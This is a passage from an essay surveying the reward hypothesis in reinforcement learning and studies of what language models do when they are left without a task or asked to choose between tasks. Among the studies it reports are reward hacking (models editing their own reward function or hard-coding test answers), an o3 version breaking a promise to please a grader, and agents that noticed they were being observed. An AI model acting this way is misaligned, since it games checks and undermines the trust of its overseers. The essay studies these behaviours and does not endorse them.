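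The paper makes no separate argument about curiosity, but it suggests two explanations. One is that investigating is useful, as when an animal hits a nut with a rock to see if it will break. The other is that evolution gave animals an intrinsic reward that serves their reproductive success. Curiosity is a means to food only in the first explanation. The second better fits the monkeys that gave up juice for useless information.

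The paper on simulated birds with evolved reward functions does not strictly conflict with Silver and colleagues' idea that a reward for food is enough, and Singh worked on both papers. Birds rewarded only for food got stuck after about one worm, but they were forgetful, and Silver and colleagues describe agents that are good at maximising reward, perhaps using algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. Real animals also have limited memories and short lives, though, so a claim about very good learners may not tell us much about them.

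TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that the thesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its supporters mainly point out that various abilities are consistent with it. That is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, which shows why planning is useful but not that a reward produced it. The best evidence in *Reward Is Enough* is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go with no reward except 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and discovered new openings. This evidence is limited because most situations in life don't have a clear winner, as Go does.

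### How a stone can maximise reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an agent's behaviour the reward function it might be maximising. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that this problem always has a useless solution. If the reward is zero everywhere, every course of action has a return of zero, so any behaviour maximises it.

A different trick makes the observed behaviour the only optimal one, by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what it actually does in that situation and 0 for anything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying on as usual has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and any departure lowers it. By this standard, a stone lying on a hillside is a perfect reward maximiser, because it gets 1 for every moment it lies still. If it had rolled down the hill, we could have assigned the reward to rolling instead.

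Silver and colleagues accept that someone can always choose a reward to fit a given behaviour, but say their claim is much stronger. A squirrel's hunger, for example, is far simpler than everything the squirrel does to satisfy it. Ng and Russell also added requirements to rule out useless reward functions, looking for simple ones under which the observed behaviour did much better than the alternatives.

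But this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered agents that may not be. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour π:

π = p(R)

A perfect planner p finds the best behaviour for a reward function R, while a person's planner might be forgetful or impulsive. The observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both p and R.

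A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at losing, or not care about the result and move out of habit. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, just as −2 × −3 equals 2 × 3. An observer therefore cannot tell the original pair from the reversed one, even by knowing what the agent would do in every possible situation.

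Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its reward, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one. For example, a player who loses could be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose, and the two descriptions differ by only two minus signs. Observers need a further assumption, such as that people who groan when they lose a piece did not want to lose it. Looking inside the agent may also help, although someone still has to decide which part of the mechanism counts as its reward.

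### Tasks that no reward can express

The reward hypothesis is easier to refute if we restrict what the reward can depend on. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the present state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on what happened earlier. This is called a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

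One of their examples works roughly like this. A robot goes back and forth between two rooms for ever, and in each room it presses either a red or a blue button. Its designer wants it to press different colours in the two rooms but doesn't mind which colour goes with which room. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ the rewards in the second. On each round trip, the robot's four possible routines earn

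| Routine | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | r₁ + γb₂ |
| Blue, then red | Yes | b₁ + γr₂ |
| Red both times | No | r₁ + γr₂ |
| Blue both times | No | b₁ + γb₂ |

The two acceptable routines together earn r₁ + b₁ + γ(r₂ + b₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four rewards can therefore make each acceptable routine earn more than either unacceptable one, because the acceptable pair would then have the higher total.

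Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in worlds with a handful of states. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Tasks were less likely to have one when the acceptable ways of doing them differed more from one another.

The designer can make a reward fit the button task by adding the robot's memory of the last button it pressed to the state, then rewarding a change of colour. Many human goals seem to need a similar addition. For example, whether I should be at the station at noon may depend on what I promised yesterday. But if a defender of the reward hypothesis can add to the state whenever a reward fails to fit, the hypothesis becomes less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

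Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal has a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A Markov reward that matches these preferences exists if and only if they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
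- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: starting two histories with the same extra experience multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1.

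The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. If the reward may depend on the whole history, these four are enough. The fifth is new, and in symbols it is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where u is the value of a history, t is the extra experience, and t·A is history A with t placed before it. Because γ(t) is never negative, the extra experience can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. The button task requires a reversal, since blue is better after red and red is better after blue.

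Goals that include a limit can violate independence. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its crash risk at or below 1%. The slow road has a risk of 0.5% and the fast road 1.5%, so the taxi should take the slow one. But if there is a 50% chance that the passenger will cancel, the overall risk of planning to take the fast road falls to 0.75%, which is within the limit, so the taxi should prefer the fast road. No single reward for speed and safety produces both preferences.

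*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent values that an agent can't compare or trade off. A judge might think one sentence more just and another more merciful, without thinking either better overall or the two equally good. Someone who would not accept any risk to a child's life for a nicer holiday violates continuity, the assumption that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be outweighed by a modest gain, although most parents accept the small risk of driving to the beach. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply to Silver and colleagues that intelligence needs several rewards instead of one number.

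Psychologists have long known that people's choices violate conditions like these. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so irrational behaviour does not show that the goal is irrational. This is reasonable, but combined with Armstrong and Mindermann's result it makes the hypothesis very hard to test on people. If someone's choices fit no reward function, a defender can always say that the person has one but is bad at maximising it.

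### Do goals come before rewards?

Some cognitive scientists object that in people, the goal often determines the reward rather than the reverse. Haas discusses what Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. Unlike a video game, the natural world doesn't award points. The taste of an apple and the warmth of a hug reach the brain as sensations, and the brain has to work out how good they are. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people set targets for themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school, much as the body has a target temperature. On this view, reward is a by-product of measuring how far away the target is.

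Some learning programs also choose a goal first. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, describe one that imagines a situation g and tries to bring it about. In simplified form, its reward is

r = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

where φ(s′) is the program's summary of the state it has just reached, and φ(g) is its summary of the goal. The closer it gets, the higher the reward. This explains how the program learns to reach g, but not why it chose g and not something else.

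Some evidence suggests that people's brains work in a similar way. In a brain-scanning experiment by Samuel McDougle, Anne Collins and colleagues, people learned from abstract images that stood for success in the task. The images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, even though people had never seen them before and had no reason to connect them with food or money. These signals depended on what people were trying to do.

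A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that a higher-level reward governs the choice of goals. Lintunen and colleagues describe programs that prefer goals at which their success rate is changing, which is a version of Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress. People may choose some goals this way, but learning progress is a less obvious explanation for a decision such as getting married. Without evidence of the higher-level reward, we are again inferring a reward from the choice it is supposed to explain.

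The short essay *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that the usual curiosity rewards cannot explain scientific curiosity. The night sky is among the most predictable things people see, yet it has fascinated scientists for millennia. In an example the essay credits to Rosa Cao, a stone pours out a constant stream of blood. After a day or two the stream is no longer surprising, but a scientist might spend a lifetime trying to explain it.

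This is a strong argument against rewards for surprise, but not against a reward for finding explanations, such as Gopnik proposed. The essay allows that some other intrinsic reward might work. The example also helps the reward hypothesis in one respect, because it shows that a specific proposal about someone's reward can be wrong.

### Shaped by reward or seeking it

An agent trained with rewards does not necessarily want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that many AI researchers had confused being trained by reward with wanting it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

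Turner's argument concerns a common family of training methods. In the simplest of these, each action changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a|s)

Here G is the return that followed, α is a small number that sets the step size, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. The higher the return, the more likely the action becomes. The return controls how much the weights change, but the network need not represent the return or aim for it.

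A trainer might press a reward button each time a robot puts away some rubbish. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the press has no thought about the button to strengthen. The robot may later work out that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to do so again. But if it cares about tidy rooms, that is a reason not to press the button.

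Turner argues that training can select agents for getting reward without producing agents that want reward. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though few people make that their main aim. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it, such as tidy rooms when an agent is rewarded for cleaning.

If Turner is right, reward can cause the robot to tidy without being the robot's goal, just as a kitten chasing string is not trying to have descendants.

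The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that real rewards never match the intended task perfectly. If a grader makes mistakes, an agent trying to do the task properly might score 90 out of 100, while one trying to please the grader scores 93. Training should gradually favour the second agent if it understands the grader well enough. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, replied that an agent that already cares about the task might deliberately avoid experiences that would make it care about reward instead. But Byrnes would weaken Turner's claim to say only that trained agents will not *necessarily* seek reward.

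Another reply is that some programs are designed to aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen thinks this is true of many reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for instance, looks ahead through possible moves for those most likely to win. Turner's essay now says that it covers only methods without such planning, which is a large exception because people plan too.

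Turner has also changed one part of the argument. A robot may have to learn about tidying long before it could learn about reward, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner therefore accepts that training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model that mainly wants its reward signal. A model that writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem may want to pass the tests and not care about the signal. When an Anthropic experiment gave a model chances to alter its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

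The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart by observation because they behave identically whenever the reward and the task agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing what a model believed about its reward. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader in training rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

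Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

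This is good evidence for Christiano's side, since reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. It does not show that the model met Turner's definition, because breaking the promise also got the task done. A model might also want the grader's approval only as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake.

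### What makes a reward an explanation

A reward explains behaviour only if it is simpler than a list of the behaviour. A single number at the end of a game, together with a search method, accounts for an enormous number of AlphaZero's moves, whereas the stone's reward only repeats what the stone does. The complexity of the search method has to count too, because a very complicated planner could make a simple reward fit any behaviour. Simplicity alone still can't identify the reward, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a planner that maximises a reward and one that minimises the negative of that reward behave identically and are about equally simple.

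There should also be evidence for the reward apart from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The curiosity rewards of the game-playing agents easily meet this requirement, because programmers wrote them. Hunger meets it too, just as it escaped Brown's objection to circular drives. The dopamine recordings from monkeys are only partial evidence, because they leave open why the signal responds to information. For Maxwell or Cavendish, we have only their work and what people wrote about them.

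Finally, an explanation based on reward has to predict how an agent will respond when the reward changes, which depends on whether the agent seeks reward or was only shaped by it. If reward only shaped the agent, a new reward should change its behaviour gradually, through further learning, and should have no effect if its weights are fixed. An agent that seeks reward should change its behaviour as soon as it finds out about the new reward. For example, a program that searches for winning chess moves would start playing to lose as soon as someone swapped the values of a win and a loss, but a network that had only learned good moves would keep playing them until new training changed its behaviour. The late version of o3 behaved more like an agent that seeks reward.

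## Language models left without a task

The late version of o3 had a coding task and a grader to satisfy. Several groups of researchers have observed what language models do when they have neither. Some models start projects, some write about their own nature, and some build towers and invent games. Like other deployed models, they receive no reward while they act, so we can't use the absence of reward to determine whether they are obeying the prompt, imitating people or following a disposition of their own.

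### Ten cycles with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model could save notes for later cycles and send messages to a human operator, who gave short replies. The model's final response in a cycle became a private note to itself, and the program immediately started the next cycle. The model could not run code or act outside the program.

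Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 worked on an algorithm inspired by ants, which mark good routes with scent. It added a second scent for routes to avoid, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by tracing the code step by step. Gemini predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself, and decided to predict only the type of action next time. Opus started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and went on to theories of consciousness. No model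 asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its run ended.

All six models had the same prompt, so the prompt alone cannot explain why they differed. But the consistency within each model is less impressive than it looks. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between 0 and 0.2, so we should expect repeated runs of one model to be similar. (Grok's runs differed even at 0.)

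The operator also had some influence. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator replied that it was there to explore freely so that people could see what emerged. In one run, after the operator mentioned being mortal, Opus concluded that finitude creates meaning. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini, which never chose a project, averaged five to eight messages to the operator per run, while the other models averaged about two or fewer. The three models' interest in themselves may have led to the messages, or the operator's replies may have encouraged that interest.

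### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) at MIT connected the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, which they named Eko, read text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Thirteen copies each spent thirty hours there alone. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept its files, including a log of events and a collection of what it had learned.

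The agents spent the time very differently. Eight climbed the Spire, the island's highest point. Agent 9 bowled the rock at ten cubes and, after throwing the ring into the sea by mistake, built a heart out of cubes as a memorial to the ring. Agent 12 never climbed anything, but every hour for 25 consecutive hours it laid out a new figure on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

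Afterwards, the researchers gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen newcomers whose notes were empty. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, and the newcomers 3.5. Eight experienced agents but only two newcomers built more than two five-block towers. The experienced agents did no better than the newcomers at building a single tall tower.

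The two groups used the same model weights, so the advantage had to come from the notes. To check this, the researchers deleted specific entries from three agents' notes and ran each version five times per task. Agent 2 had written down that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. Without that entry, it built two towers on average instead of six, and its results on the other tasks did not change. Agent 7, by contrast, had wrongly recorded that it should stack blocks by throwing them because placing was unreliable, and it built taller towers without that entry.

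Six agents discovered a technique that the designers did not know was possible. When Agent 1 threw a block straight up while standing, the block reached a height of 19.55. When it threw one while rising in a jump, the block reached 32.24, about six units higher than the agent had predicted. The agent suspected that the block was picking up some of the agent's own speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should not go as high as one thrown while standing, even if released from higher up. The agent tried this, and the block reached only 16.27.

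The simulator's code shows that the agent was right:

v(block) = s d + 6 u + 0.35 v(body)

Here s is the speed of the throw, d its direction, u one unit straight up, and v(body) the velocity of the agent's body. OpenAI's Codex added the last term without being asked when it wrote the code. After the researchers deleted the technique from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds.

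Agent 1's experiment was good because its prediction could easily have failed. It also shows that unassigned exploration can produce useful knowledge. But as with the kitten's play, we can't tell from a later benefit why the agent explored.

### Does it count as play?

The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga argued in *Homo Ludens* (1938) that play is voluntary, follows its own rules within its own limits of time and place, and brings no material gain. The ethologist Gordon Burghardt needed criteria for animals, which cannot explain their motives. In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), he proposed five:

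- The behaviour does not fully serve a practical function where it occurs.
- It is spontaneous, pleasurable or done for its own sake.
- It differs in form or timing from the serious version.
- The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way.
- The animal is well fed, healthy and free from stress.

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signatures of play based on such theories. The agents made up unnecessary rules, as when agent 1 hopped around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. They returned to activities in new forms, as agent 12 did with its figures. They also played make-believe. For example, agent 10 arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and stood among them as the hour hand.

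The agents also showed the remaining signature: they pursued activities for their own sake and were not strongly attached to their goals. The best example is agent 10's juggling. A program it had written reported fifty successful rounds with two blocks in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, since a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. It cancelled its record, corrected the program and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

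Nobody would have rewarded the agent for this honesty, and the juggling had no practical use, so the honesty looks like something done for its own sake. But coding assistants are supposed to check their results, and training may well have rewarded them for doing so. The agent could therefore have been applying a work habit to a game.

Whether the activity was voluntary is also doubtful. Huizinga wrote that play to order is no longer play. Nobody ordered the agents to play, but they could not leave. Whenever one ended its turn, it received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers introduced the hourly resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. Thirty hours of activity is therefore not evidence that interest lasted thirty hours. Burghardt's last criterion, which includes being well fed, hardly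 applies to agents that never need food.

### A language model as judge

The study's play scores depend entirely on Claude Opus 5, a language model that read the transcripts, picked out episodes of play and rated each from 0 to 100 on every signature. Over ten hours, the Opus 4.7 agents accumulated about five times the score of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In a separate search, a language model found 682 episodes of play in 23 runs, with averages of about 38 per run for Opus 4.7, 22 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5.

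The researchers removed the models' names from the transcripts for scoring, gave the judge examples to anchor its scale, and counted only actions on the island, not talk about them. In the search for episodes, the judge could report that it had found none. But a Claude model may recognise play more readily in another Claude model's writing. The scores also add up over episodes, so a busier agent tends to get a higher total.

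A bigger problem is that the scale for the last signature does not measure whether an activity is done for its own sake. Someone who starts a tower, turns it into a bridge and keeps extending it scores 100 on the rubric, but a builder working for pay could do the same.

Szeider's study shows how much such judges can disagree. Each of the six models rated all 18 runs for signs of conscious experience, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5 gave Sonnet's runs an average of 3.7, and Grok gave them 9.3. Judges of play might agree more, because consciousness is much harder to judge than whether someone is following a made-up rule. Comparing them with human raters would help to show whether they do. The results on the later tasks are more reliable, since they come from counting towers and objects.

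### Conversations that drift towards bliss

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes conversations between two copies of the model. The prompts were open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or empty messages representing silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points.

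Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. About one in six conversations used the spiral emoji, and one used it 2,725 times.

The drift also occurred when the model had something to do. In automated safety tests that gave it a task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. But the drift did depend on the copies being unable to leave. When they could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, after discussing consciousness and exchanging thanks but before reaching the mantras and silence. If the model were seeking bliss, we would expect it to stay. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish offer another reading, that most people don't pursue blissful states either,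 even though they have heard of them.

Bowman favours the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that each copy slightly exaggerates a tendency it finds in the other's messages. If each reply strengthens warmth and wonder by 10%, they will be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies, while a tendency that grows by 5% per reply will be only about four times as strong. A small advantage could thus decide where every conversation ends. But simple amplification would make the conversations more and more excited, whereas they become calm and almost empty. Amplification also doesn't explain why spirituality has the advantage. Bowman suspects post-training taught Claude to take conversations in a warm, curious direction.

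Later research has found similar drift in other companies' models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the spiritual state in the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the conversations and had to place each one in one of six phases leading to spiritual silence. These phases can show how far a conversation moved toward that silence, but not whether it was moving toward something else.

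Bliss may be only one of many such end points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics. Whatever the topic, each model's debates ended in a characteristic region of a map of meaning and style. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. When different models debated, Claude Haiku shifted its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners.

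### How much did the instructions contribute?

Szeider told the models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but he also called each one an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that must "proactively choose what to explore" in the same prompt. A model that then chooses a topic and explores it is following instructions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) goes further by requiring its agent to set itself a task as a step in the program, so it can show which tasks a model picks, but not whether the model would pick one unasked.

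The agents on the island had a file that described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and they were prompted to embody it. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a prompt that gave little more than the locations of their workspace and the island. Judging by these agents' notes, the researchers saw no clear difference between their range of activities and that of the original agents.

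This is good evidence that the file was not the main reason for the variety. But the comparison used a fixed list of activities, which limits how much difference it could show, and these five runs are not part of the play scores or the catalogue of episodes. We therefore do not know whether the agents would have been as fond of rules and make-believe without the file. The agents were also still encouraged in other ways. They had a notes file with advice to label hypotheses and record what would confirm or refute them, which may have led to some of the experiments, and the program told them to continue whenever they stopped.

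GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 agents had the full persona file but did much less. Only one of five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and these agents spent more time resting or tidying their files than acting on the island. Telling a model that it is curious is evidently not enough to make it act that way. These agents also ran in different coding assistants, each with its own standard instructions, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models.

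A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being observed. In early runs, before the researchers had properly isolated the agents, some agents worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

### Imitation, persona or disposition

Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for the patterns is training on human writing, which includes project plans, Buddhist texts and stories about machines that wonder whether they are conscious. Cloos and colleagues reply that their agents cannot simply have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new and they learned things there that later proved useful. This rules out copying, but imitation can be more flexible. A model that can write like an inquisitive scientist could do so about a new island, and because its commands really move the blocks,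 it would be running real experiments as it imitated one.

Imitation alone does not easily explain why models differ so much, because they presumably learned from much of the same text. GPT-5 and o3 always produced something a client might want, while Opus always turned to philosophy. Post-training, which differs between companies, is a more likely source of these differences. The spiritual drift also seems to vary from one model to the next. *Section 5*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports less of it in that model than in two earlier Claude models.

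Post-training might produce these tendencies by giving the model a persona. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that whatever "self" a model has is mainly the assistant character that post-training shapes. For example, post-trained models can recognise their own text, while base models cannot. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) suggests that a post-trained model may treat the assistant's words as its own actions, which affect what it will read next, rather than just predicting what the assistant would say.

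If that is right, a persona and a disposition of the model's own are not clear alternatives. Fish thinks that a character might be an agent of some kind if it is stable enough and can be used to predict what the system does. People's characters are also shaped heavily by upbringing, and we still regard those characters as their own. Still, a tendency that belongs to the assistant persona should disappear when the model takes on a different character, while a deeper disposition should remain.

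The runs do contain some evidence of agency at a smaller scale. Agent 9 set itself the goal of having the ring around its body. When the command to place it there failed, the agent put the ring at the spot where the simulator returns agents that fall off the island, then stepped off the edge and reappeared inside the ring. But a model that was obeying its persona file or playing an inventive character could have done the same, so this is weak evidence of any lasting motive to play.

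### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would turn one base model into several assistants with different characters and leave each on the island. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable kind of training. The researchers made 1,200 short dialogues about the model's identity for each of five ideas of what it is, and removed anything that stated or implied a preference, desire or intention. If the resulting models chose different activities, they would not have learned those choices directly from the dialogues.

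The agents would need a plain prompt, a blank notes file and a command that ends the run, with no message urging them to continue. The original base model should take part too, after seeing a few examples of the commands that involve no play. Finally, the usual assistant should repeat the experiment with a prompt that describes it as happiest sitting still. The explanations predict different results:

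| Explanation | Base model | Assistants with new characters | Usual assistant described as happiest sitting still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the prompt | Little play | Little play | Little play |
| Imitating human writing | Plays | Most of them play | Little play |
| Persona from post-training | Little or erratic play | Depends on the character | Some play |
| Disposition of the model's own | Could go either way | All of them play | Keeps playing |

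Researchers have tried parts of this. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the post-trained one and found that the post-trained model described the world as less good, less safe and less alive. But they used a questionnaire, which does not show what either model would do with twelve cubes and no task. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its default persona. Researchers can push the activity along that direction, even in a base model, so they could strengthen or weaken the persona on the island without retraining.

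The results could still be hard to interpret if the usual assistant did nothing. A curious person may also do nothing because others expect it, so inactivity would not show that the model had no disposition to play. Continued play would be stronger evidence about that disposition, because the prompt would discourage play and the agent could end the run at any time.

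## Language models choosing between tasks

A model left without a task gives nothing up by starting a project or writing about itself, so a choice between two tasks is a stricter test, at least if the model must then do the one it picks. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from choices, from stated preferences, which people report. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for revealed preferences in 20 language models from ten developers.

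A model that consistently chooses the same kind of task could simply have a habit of answering in a certain way. If it has a motive of its own, it should also work harder or give something up for what it prefers. Another test is to change the model's persona and see whether the preference persists. The same test applies to what models do when left without a task.

### Picking a task and then doing it

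In the first experiment, each model chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 40 temperatures to Celsius or converting 80. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). In the second, the model chose which of two questions to answer, and most were real questions from Quora. In the third, it chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a set that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations.

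Each model named its choice on the first line and then started work. To save money, the researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but the models had not been told this when they chose.

Wang and colleagues turned the choices between questions and between professional tasks into scores like chess ratings:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E₁ − E₂ + α)/400))

P(first) is the probability that the model picks the option it sees first, E₁ and E₂ are the scores of the two options, and α measures the model's tendency to pick whichever comes first. If α is 0, the model picks the higher-scoring option 76% of the time when it leads by 200 points and 97% of the time when it leads by 600. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks about 257 times for every time it picked the second.

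The models could not answer that they had no preference. But a model with no preference should choose each option about equally often once the order of the options is taken into account, so forcing a choice does not by itself produce large differences in score.

### Long lists

Most models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the two tasks required about the same amount of text. If output length is a fair measure of effort, the models were not just saving effort.

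The difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and a standard index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues argue that training does not explain this, because developers want models that will do dull work. But if training rewarded only flawless answers, models might have learned to avoid long lists of conversions, where a mistake is more likely, and not lists of metaphors, which have no wrong entries. A model that converts each number correctly 99% of the time will get a list of 80 entirely right about 45% of the time, and a list of 160 only about 20% of the time. More capable models make fewer mistakes, however, so this explanation implies that they should avoid long lists less, and they seem to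 avoid them more.

Aversion to tedium is therefore the study's best evidence for a preference that nobody intended, but it could still come from imitation. People often complain about clerical work, and a model playing a clever, educated assistant might avoid it as part of the role, just as it writes in a clever, educated way.

### "Leisure" questions

The most popular questions in the second experiment came from the models' own writing. Wang and colleagues first asked each model to write 20 essays about anything it wanted. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative" and only 19 "whimsical", the next most common label. Memory was the most popular topic, followed by attention.

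Llama then read essays of this kind and wrote questions that might have prompted them. For example, it turned an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi into a casual question about what makes fungi so special. The researchers called 20 of these "leisure" questions and mixed them with 180 real ones. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other type, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and solving technical problems ranked next. All 20 models tended to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgements.

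The researchers describe this as a preference for leisure over work. But they built the questions from text that the models readily produce, so the models may simply have picked the questions they could answer most easily. Each model also saw questions based on other models' essays, but this does little to rule that out, because the essays were so alike. In addition, a language model wrote every leisure question, while people wrote all the others, and models may favour the style of machine-written text.

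One could test whether familiarity explains this preference by basing questions on something else models produce easily, such as their standard advice on writing a CV. If models chose those questions just as often, familiarity would be the better explanation. If they still preferred to write about memory and silence, the case for a real interest would be stronger.

The models' use of tools also counts against a strong wish to contemplate. When Wang and colleagues gave them free time with a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models may write reflective essays when invited to write about anything because people write such essays when given the same invitation.

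### Unwelcome truths

The models also labelled the questions for 15 features, such as how much harm an answer could do. A question to which an honest answer would be unwelcome scored 310 points lower than a similar question without that feature, so a model would choose it over the other only about 14% of the time. Obscene questions scored 463 points lower, and questions where an answer could be very helpful scored 204 points higher.

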